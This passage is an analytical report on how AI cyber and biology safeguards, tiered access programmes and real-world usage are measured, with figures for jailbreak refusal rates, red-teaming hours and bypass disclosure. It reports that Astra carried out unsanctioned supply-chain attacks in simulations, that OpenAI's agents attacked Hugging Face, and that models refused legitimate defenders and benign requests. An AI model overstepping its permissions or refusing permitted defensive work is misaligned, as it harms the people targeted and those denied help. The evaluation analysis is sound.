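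Anthropic published a fuller version after Fable 5 returned, which it labels an early draft. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for instance if a narrow bypass has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but not lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works everywhere. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the report would presumably be rated CJS-0.

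The draft has not become a common standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) says that the company and its industry partners are working to define a common rating system.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021, to show how the baseline for capability gain moves. A bypass that led a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could would have rated as serious. The same output rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A severity rating therefore needs a date, as does a figure for deployed capability. The rating also depends on other companies' products. If a rival released a strong model with weak safeguards, some Fable 5 bypasses would be rated less severe. The line between permitted and blocked requests can also move, because Anthropic aims to block only the vulnerability finding that other widely available models cannot match.

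### What a refusal rate measures

Severity ratings apply to known bypasses. Developers estimate how often attacks succeed by running a fixed set of hostile prompts and counting refusals. On OpenAI's cyber set, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9–64.1%). The intervals, which come from the system card, are far apart, so chance does not explain the gap.

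OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers it runs in production, so neither figure is the share of attacks that fail against the live service. The classifiers would presumably have stopped some of the remaining attacks. OpenAI also had attacker models write the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. This explains some of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and makes the improvement look larger than it would on attacks chosen without regard to either model. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the test more informative about new attacks. However, the 91.5% combines both halves, and a separate score for the held-out half would be more useful.

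The biology results show how much the choice of prompts matters.

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe requests written as jailbreaks: refused | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Severe requests in OpenAI's general refusal test: handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmful requests in SecureBio's test: refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests in SecureBio's test: allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

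OpenAI could accurately report either that GPT-5.6 Sol handles 94% of severe biology requests safely or that it refuses 10% of them. The 94% figure comes from a mixture of synthetic, red-team and real prompts, and the 10% figure comes from prompts selected to defeat models like it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards in place on both harmful and benign requests. Astra refused about 17 percentage points more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it also refused more of the benign ones, 4.7% compared with 1%. A refusal rate is still a crude measure of risk because the answers that get through vary substantially in how dangerous they are, as SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

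A single rate also hides differences between accounts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with an unflagged account may therefore get past the safeguard more often than a flagged user would.

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 41%, ten attempts would almost always be enough. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and repeated tries can get an account banned. OpenAI's multi-turn test gives the attacker a limited number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. This is a better measure of a safeguard against determined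 misusers than the average refusal rate.

### What outsiders have checked

Most of these figures come from the developers. The strongest claim of independent support for Fable 5's safeguards is Anthropic's statement that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That verdict is public only in Anthropic's words, without a test set or a success rate, and it covers safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. CAISI may not be free to add details. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

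Where their results are known, government testers have found many weaknesses in safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that both institutes found a range of vulnerabilities in earlier versions of its classifiers, before and after deployment. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's testers found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. The institute also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but Astra's cyber classifiers were off, so this is evidence about the model rather than its safeguards.

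OpenAI also had four private organizations attack Astra's safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, the testers could see which layer had blocked an attempt, and they found no bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI also used the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and it found new bypasses that produced help with exploit development. OpenAI says it has since added mitigations. Those bypasses may not have met the severity criteria either, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Still, a report that testers found nothing means little unless it describes what access they had.

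The same problem affects counts of testing hours. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal bypass for Fable 5, and it puts its external red-teaming at more than 1,000 hours. Tech Jacks Solutions describes that figure as a vendor claim without independent verification. Even if the figure is accurate, 1,000 hours is not much. If testers found universal bypasses at a constant average rate, 1,000 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, one full-time attacker would expect to find a bypass in about two months, and a hundred attackers working in parallel would expect one within a few hours.

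Assuming a constant rate is also generous, because a specialist is far more likely than a novice to find a bypass in a given hour, and testing done before a new classifier is added only partly applies afterward. The time experts need to find a working bypass is more informative than the time they spent without finding one. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort required between two models released six months apart.

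Testing continues after release, but the public may not hear about the results. Anthropic now lets anyone submit cyber bypasses for Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* welcomes this but notes that the programme is unpaid and limited to cyber, and that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A lack of published bypasses is therefore weak evidence that safeguards are strong, especially for models from those laboratories.

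## Who is given which version of a model?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator in four sizes, but published only the smallest. It released the next two sizes in May and August and the largest in November, and watched for misuse between releases. Each release gave everyone the weights of a stronger model, and OpenAI could not take them back.

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers and let people from a waiting list use the model through an API. Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, argued for this approach in general in 2022 and called it "structured access". People use the model without receiving its weights, so the developer can offer safer uses, hold back dangerous ones, and keep people from copying or modifying the model.

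Structured access also changed how staged release works. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as models of increasing size, and at any moment everyone could download the same ones. By 2026, developers usually staged a release by user group. A developer gives a few organizations the least restricted version of a new model, then gives more groups access or offers the public a version with stronger safeguards.

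### The access programmes of 2026

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to organizations, starting in April with the launch partners of Project Glasswing, which according to Anthropic included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Fortune (2026) reported that these other organizations could scan open-source code as well as their own systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, puts the initial group at roughly 50 and announces about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements before joining. By then the partners came from over 15 countries, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

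OpenAI gave access to individuals as well as organizations from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme opened in February with an automated identity check, in which users submit a photo of a government-issued ID (Willison, 2026). In April OpenAI added higher tiers, the highest of which gives access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specially trained model. Quartz (2026) reported that the programme reached thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams.

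The table relies mainly on the two companies' announcements. The order of Astra's rollout comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and the terms for GPT-6 Cyber come from International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

| Date (2026) | Model and programme | Who has access | What it unlocks | How users qualify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
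| February | OpenAI models, Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified individuals, a limited set of organizations | Fewer interruptions on security tasks | Automated identity check |
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing | About 50 organizations, then about 200 from June | Finding and fixing flaws in critical software | Partnership with Anthropic, security requirements |
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber, highest Trusted Access tiers | Approved defenders | More sensitive security tasks | Proof of work as a defender, separate application |
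| Before July 9 | GPT-5.6 preview (Sol and two smaller models) | A small group of trusted partners | Early use of the models | Chosen partners, with participation disclosed to the US government |
| August 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Vulnerability discovery, malware analysis, incident response | Identity check, legal attestations, monitoring |
| August 10 | GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Approved specialists | Exploit validation, advanced vulnerability research | As for Blue, with a request for Red access |
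| September 1 (announced) | GPT-6 Astra, alpha testers | Defenders of critical infrastructure, including the US government | Astra's advanced cyber functions | Selection by OpenAI |
| From September 3 | GPT-6 Astra, public version | Some Daybreak organizations first, then paying ChatGPT users and API developers | General use, code review, patching | Ordinary account |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber, Daybreak Red | Select Red customers | Exploit development, penetration testing | Red approval, approved networks for API requests |
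| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists | Advanced cyber and biology work | Separate verification programmes for each field |

Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30.

Most of these programmes have widened, though not steadily. According to OpenAI, the US government asked for the limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accompanied the wider launch on July 9. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized because Astra's staggered release had annoyed customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI planned to admit all approved Red customers "over the coming weeks".

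According to a notice in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 returned for "a set of US organizations" after the June suspension. Glasswing had partners in many other countries, so a count of 200 partners would have overstated access that week. Access has since widened, and security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programmes. Anthropic still retains data for 30 days by default, but eligible security customers who already had an exemption can keep their exemption for now.

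A published result for an access tier is weak evidence that anyone in that tier has the model. On September 1, OpenAI published exploit results for Astra "with Daybreak Blue access" and said in the same post that Blue customers would get the model's advanced functions after the alpha testers.

### Between released and restricted

GPT-6 Astra is released and GPT-6 Cyber is restricted, in the ordinary sense of the words. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports a score of 42.4% for Astra. A reader who took these as scores for two products would conclude that the public gets about seven-eighths of the restricted capability.

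The public gets a far more restricted version, which reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI presumably measured Astra's 42.4% score on ExploitGym with relaxed safeguards. In the system card, only 2.4% of exploit requests got through the standard safeguards. If the same share of ExploitGym tasks got through and Astra solved 42.4% of them, a public user would score about 1%. The two sets of tasks differ, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

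GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with further training for vulnerability research, so its users get different weights as well as looser safeguards. On the rough figures above, the looser safeguards account for about 41 of the 47 points between public Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, and the further training for about six. Some of those six may reflect refusals, if Astra declined a few tasks even with relaxed safeguards. But OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026).

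Anthropic's pair is easier to interpret because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like their predecessors, differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic reports a gap of 0.7 points (74.6% and 75.3%) on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents. But its comparison gives only the Mythos score for the cybersecurity tests, so customers can't see how Fable 5.2 would perform on them.

Extra training can also make a restricted model worse at some tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to the cyber model sometimes writing shorter reports. Sol also did best on ExploitBench, a harder exploitation test, under the standard limit of 300 turns. A team with Red access may still want Sol for part of its work. OpenAI's results contradict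 Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, which reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models at all tasks.

Daybreak Blue is hard to place on a scale from released to restricted. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for exploit chains, authentication bypass and similar advanced work:

| Model and access | Advanced cyber requests completed |
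| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

By this measure, Blue approval adds almost nothing. Blue removes the system-level safeguards, but Sol still refuses these requests because of its training. A November test gave a similar result for Astra. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, failing one, while Astra with Blue access refused them all. Those figures imply about 20 tasks, and completing zero of 20 is still compatible with a true completion rate of up to about 14%.

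In Astra's system card, the model completed 92% of proof-of-concept requests under the relaxed safeguards for vetted defenders, which are presumably those of Blue. Blue therefore gives nearly full access on this test but none on another.

These completion rates also measure willingness more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the advanced requests but scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, which requires working exploits.

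The public version of Astra has more than one tier. OpenAI sets a stricter boundary for flagged accounts and applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18. Even Red customers face limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

### How to measure reach

The published figures for each programme's reach count users in different units. Anthropic counted organizations in Glasswing. OpenAI counted individuals and teams in April, and in November it said that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. The Vanguard USA reports that figure without dividing it between Blue and Red. A partner the size of Microsoft could have more eligible engineers than a hundred small teams. Comparable figures would give the number of organizations in each tier and the number of people at those organizations with working credentials.

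Some organizations benefit from a restricted model without having access to it. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets security vendors use the trusted-access version of GPT-5.5 in products and services for their customers. According to OpenAI, these vendors can do penetration testing and incident response for customers. But it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* points out that the customers of an approved partner don't automatically get direct access. A hospital may therefore have its network tested by a contractor using a model that the hospital's own staff can't use. A measure of reach should have separate counts for organizations that can send requests to the model and organizations whose systems it examines.

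User counts also need to be weighted by the tasks each tier unlocks. On OpenAI's advanced cyber requests, approval for Blue raised the completion rate by 0.5 percentage points over the public version, and approval for Red raised it by 93.5. A thousand Blue approvals therefore added about as much access to this kind of work as five Red ones. This comparison understates what Blue adds overall, because OpenAI designed the tier for jobs like malware analysis, which the test leaves out. An evaluator would need a separate set of tasks for each kind of work, with results for every tier on each set.

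What an approved user can get done also depends on how much use they can afford. According to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber*, the model costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. Token prices don't show what a finished job costs, but one large project gives an indication. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The Vanguard USA reports that TechCrunch put the cost of the bug hunt at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. At that average, a small team with $10,000 could afford about eight exploits, not counting the cost of paying someone to check them.

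OpenAI has partly addressed this. Its *Daybreak* page offers $1 billion of subsidized access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. That would pay for over 800 projects the size of the Linux one, if OpenAI values the subsidy on the same basis as TechCrunch's figure. The page invites these groups to register their interest, so $1 billion is the most they might receive. The amount they have spent after six months will be a better measure.

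The last quantity is leakage, the use of a restricted tier by people the developer never approved. An outsider might steal a password, borrow a colleague's account or apply under the name of an invented security firm. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys from September, which guards against stolen passwords, and limiting GPT-6 Cyber's API to approved networks makes a stolen API key less useful outside them. Neither measure stops an approved employee from running a request for someone else.

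The risk of a leak rises as a programme grows. Suppose each approved organization has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with 50 organizations, 18% with 200 and 95% with 3,000. The harm from each leak depends on the tier. For the advanced cyber requests above, an intruder in a Blue account would gain almost nothing over a public user.

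Developers can test their vetting by paying people to apply under false identities. If 50 such applications all failed, the true approval rate for impostors could still be as high as 6%, so a useful test needs a few hundred. The test should also include genuine defenders from small or little-known organizations, because a programme can keep out impostors by rejecting everyone.

### The dispute over who decides

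When OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber in April, it argued for broad access and said it should not centrally decide who may defend themselves. Identity checks and proof of legitimate work were supposed to replace a hand-picked list. Anthropic had just taken the opposite course, warning that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that defenders need time to patch. A small group that maintains widely used software can fix flaws for everyone who runs it. In their first weeks, the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, by Anthropic's count.

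OpenAI's conduct since April only partly fits its principle. Individuals can still apply to both Daybreak tiers, and the subsidies should help organizations that could not otherwise pay. But Willison noticed at the time that OpenAI's best security tools still required a separate application through a Google form, and the company has kept control of the top tier ever since. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, Forlini (2026) reports for Fortune that only a handful of partners would get those features at first and that OpenAI declined to name them. GPT-6 Cyber also went to selected customers first. OpenAI does decide centrally, at least for a while, who may use its most capable models to defend themselves.

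Anthropic has moved the other way. It quadrupled Glasswing within two months, released Fable 5 to the public a week later, and now accepts applications for Mythos 5.2. This fits its stated goal of broadening access over time, and it has required vetting for the strongest cyber functions throughout. By November the two companies' programmes looked much more alike than in April. Both sell a public model with strong safeguards and offer a less restricted one to applicants they approve. The main remaining difference is that Anthropic's less restricted model has the same weights as its public one.

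Critics of both companies object that private firms are rationing a means of defence. The strongest example is Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. According to Forlini, it tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models have often refused requests from many other defenders. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

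The researchers' objection is strong for tasks that open-weight models already do well, because refusing those requests hinders defenders and barely slows attackers. It is weaker for tasks involving the previously unknown flaws in hardened systems that led OpenAI to rate Astra "Critical". If attackers have no comparable model, a restricted tier keeps them from getting one, and the companies can reasonably ask defenders to accept some delay. The dispute therefore depends partly on how far each restricted tier exceeds the best open-weight model on each task, which neither company has published in a usable form.

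Even good rules for access leave open who should set them. OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical revenue stream, so it has a commercial interest in whom it approves, and a customer it rejects may compete with one it accepts. Governments can take part in the choice, as the preview of GPT-5.6 shows, but that mainly helps organizations the US government knows and trusts. Not every outsider objects to the companies' role. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that the two Daybreak tiers were "a good first step". Outsiders could fairly assess how the companies choose customers if each company published its criteria and the number of applications it accepts and rejects, by country and size of organization.

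## How much of a model's capability do its users draw on?

Two people with the same access tier can get very different results from the same model, depending on their harness and settings. If a product lacks a feature, its users' deployed capability is lower, whereas a user who leaves an available feature off lowers only their own used capability.

### One model in two harnesses

On September 3, 2026, the day its rollout began, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with a Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a high score requires solving the games efficiently.

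The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model sees the game, picks an action, and decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter adds two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. The other, compaction, replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, from which the model can continue.

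OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness that July. With both settings enabled, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth of the output tokens. Without them, Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again, and the harness discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra are consistent with this result.

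| Reasoning effort (Astra) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | How much less the Adapter run cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 53% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 44% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 60% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 54% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 51% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 34% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at max effort, the gap is 36 points, and at low effort it is about 80. Changing the effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by only three in the Provider Adapter. Perhaps longer thinking partly makes up for lost memory, so it helps less when the model keeps its reasoning. That wouldn't explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort.

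TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is still far ahead, but the larger gap reflects both a better model and a better harness.

Most of OpenAI's customers probably have the better harness. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Developers can get both through its Responses API, which it recommends over the older Chat Completions API. A company whose software discards the reasoning between requests may get performance closer to the 62.7%. For a single short question, the difference hardly matters because there is no earlier reasoning to keep.

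Tools can further extend what the model does. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. In one maze game, Astra wrote a navigation program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is the relevant measure for users whose product includes a code sandbox.

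### Effort and price

Reasoning effort can make a large difference in office work too. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's effort settings span 407 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, its test of professional tasks. Elo is a rating system for head-to-head contests, and under the usual formula a 407-point lead means winning about 91% of them. At max effort, Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5 by 114 points, which corresponds to winning about 66% of contests. On this test, a user could lose more by choosing the wrong effort setting than the weaker model.

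Higher effort settings cost more because Opus 5 writes about eight times as many output tokens at max effort as at low. On the Intelligence Index, Opus 5 at max effort scored 61 at an average of $2.03 per task, while Fable 5 with fallback scored 60 at $2.75.

Subscribers pay a flat fee, so usage limits affect them more than token prices do. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would pay for 78 years of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month. Plus includes the same model, but OpenAI would presumably cut a subscriber off long before she used that much computing.

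### How developers study private conversations

Benchmarks can measure what these settings make possible, but researchers can only learn which settings people choose from records of real use, most of which belong to the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI to classify conversations, so that employees don't have to read private messages, and publish the totals.

Anthropic's tool for this is Clio. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) describes an early study that used Clio on about a million conversations from a seven-day period. For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, such as how much autonomy it had and how successful it was. OpenAI's studies also rely on automated classification and aggregated data.

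Protecting privacy makes the method somewhat less accurate. Researchers can't read the transcripts to check the labels, so Anthropic tests the labeling on internal data where it can. In one such test, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also leaves out groups of similar tasks that too few customers perform. This hardly affects an average, but if a few skilled users have found something dangerous that the model does well, the published data will probably not include it.

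### Use compared with measured ability

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how long people let Claude work alone. It uses 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program) from the public API and sessions in Claude Code, including samples of 500,000. The API calls come from many customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link them into sessions. In Claude Code it can measure a whole turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

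The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the roughly three months to early January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic contrasts these durations with an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

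The comparison with METR's figure is weak evidence for an overhang, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is the time a human would take to do the task. A model might finish the same task in 40 minutes, so the longest Claude Code turns could already be near the limit of what the model can do.

Anthropic also argues that turn length rose smoothly, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. This argument is more persuasive, but turn length could also have risen smoothly if users moved to new models gradually. The user base was also changing, doubling between January and mid-February.

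The reasons for stopping are more informative. When Claude stopped by itself, it was asking for approval in 11% of cases and requesting missing credentials or access in 12%, and a missing password is not evidence about the model's ability. When users interrupted, 7% had received enough help to continue alone and another 7% wanted to take the next step themselves. But 32% interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, so some interruptions reflect limits of the system.

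Experienced users also let Claude Code act without approval more often. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to supervise the work instead of approving each step. Some of new users' caution comes from Claude Code's default setting, which requires manual approval.

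The June edition of the Economic Index has a better test of the product's influence. Anthropic (2026) had a classifier rate Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. Among conversations that used a Sonnet model, the difference was still 0.26 points, so it does not come only from Claude Code users having stronger models. The median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat and Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. However, the people who choose Claude Code may simply be more willing to delegate.

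A separate Anthropic study, on labour-market impacts, measures the range of tasks instead of their length. It compares Anthropic's usage data with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which job tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast. The ratings imply that models could help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude's observed coverage is 33%.

These figures don't show that people use a third of what Claude can do. The 94% is a 2023 judgment of what was possible, sometimes with additional software, and nobody tested Claude on those tasks. The 33% gives only half weight to tasks that people do together with Claude. If people used Claude for every task in an occupation but always worked alongside it, coverage would be 50%. The 33% could therefore represent significant use on anything from a third to two-thirds of tasks, weighted by working time.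 The ratings also aren't a strict upper limit, since about 3% of observed use was on tasks rated infeasible.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking a random sample of Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. It linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to up to 20 of each person's sessions. The share they reported was systematically higher than the observed coverage for their occupations. However, the respondents were unusually heavy users, and Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical jobs. Their answers are also opinions about what AI can do, and people can easily misjudge that for tasks they have never tried with it.

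OpenAI mostly compares users with each other. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) counts reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The paper also reports that among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning, and 12% had never used search.

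The figures for unused tools are the most direct evidence here of a gap between deployed and used capability, if those users' employers had left the tools on. The sevenfold gap is harder to interpret because it compares two groups of users, whereas OpenAI defines the overhang as the difference between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI calls its measure an imperfect proxy. The paper also promotes OpenAI's programme for governments, so the company benefits if readers find the gap alarming.

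OpenAI reports an even larger and faster-growing gap among businesses. According to *Enterprise signals*, firms in the top 10% by AI use generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as firms in the middle 10%, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) describes the token measure as a proxy for depth of use. However, coding agents write a lot of text, so some of the widening may come from firms adopting Codex at different speeds. By June, Codex produced 64% of the tokens that enterprise customers generated in Codex and ChatGPT combined.

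### From use to capability

Low use has many possible explanations besides the model being unable to do a task. A lawyer may distrust the model, a small firm may find it too expensive, and an accountant may keep using a spreadsheet out of habit. The model may also do a task well in a form that doesn't fit the job. Anthropic gives the example of authorizing drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully suitable for a language model but which Anthropic had not observed Claude doing. Legal constraints, software requirements or the need for human checks could explain this even if Claude would do the task perfectly.

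Suppose a group of workers has 100 tasks, gives 30 of them to a model, and gets good results on 24. If nobody has tried the model on the other 70, the deployed capability could be anything from 24 to 94 tasks. The 80% success rate doesn't narrow the range, because workers probably chose tasks they expected the model to do well.

Researchers could narrow it by running the other 70 tasks through the same product, at the same access tier and with ordinary settings, and having experts grade the results. If the model succeeded on 35 of them, the deployed capability would be 59 tasks and the workers would be using about 41% of it. Researchers could then change the price, the default settings or the training for a random half of the workers to find out what was limiting use. None of the usage studies above includes such a test.

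Heavy use is just as hard to interpret. In a study of about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Users are unlikely to spend that long on something useless, but the hours include time spent correcting mistakes.

Token counts are a worse measure, because a struggling model can write more than a successful one. In OpenAI's own ARC-AGI-3 experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score while writing a sixth as much. But in Artificial Analysis' results, Opus 5 did better work with eight times the tokens. A firm that uses 8.3 times as many tokens as another could therefore be doing more work, using higher effort settings or running an inefficient harness.

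Anthropic (2026) found in the March edition of its Economic Index that experienced users were more likely to get responses that Claude judged successful. PPC Land reports that the study used a million conversations from one week in February, and that the advantage of people with at least six months' experience persisted after controls for task, model, country and use case. Experienced users may have learned to write better prompts, or people who got poor results in their first month may have stopped using Claude, leaving the more successful ones in the experienced group. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations. Anthropic would also need to check Claude's judgments against real outcomes, such as whether code from a conversation was still in use a month later.

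### The evaluation contract

Other industries have had similar trouble with operational data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses automated driving. Companies testing automated vehicles in California have reported their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stops driving or a human takes over. Ranking companies by disengagements per mile can mislead, because one company may test on quiet roads and another in a crowded city centre. California's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons between them.

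Crash reports to the US road safety regulator have other problems. Some companies have better access to crash information than others, several reports may describe the same crash, and the data do not include the miles driven. For example, a hypothetical company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with five crashes in a million miles, despite having more crashes. Their rates are also comparable only if they drive in similar conditions.

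Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states the assumptions needed to draw a claim about performance from operational data. The evaluator starts with the claim and works out what evidence it requires. The table applies their requirements to the claim that people use only a third of Claude's ability in computer and mathematical jobs.

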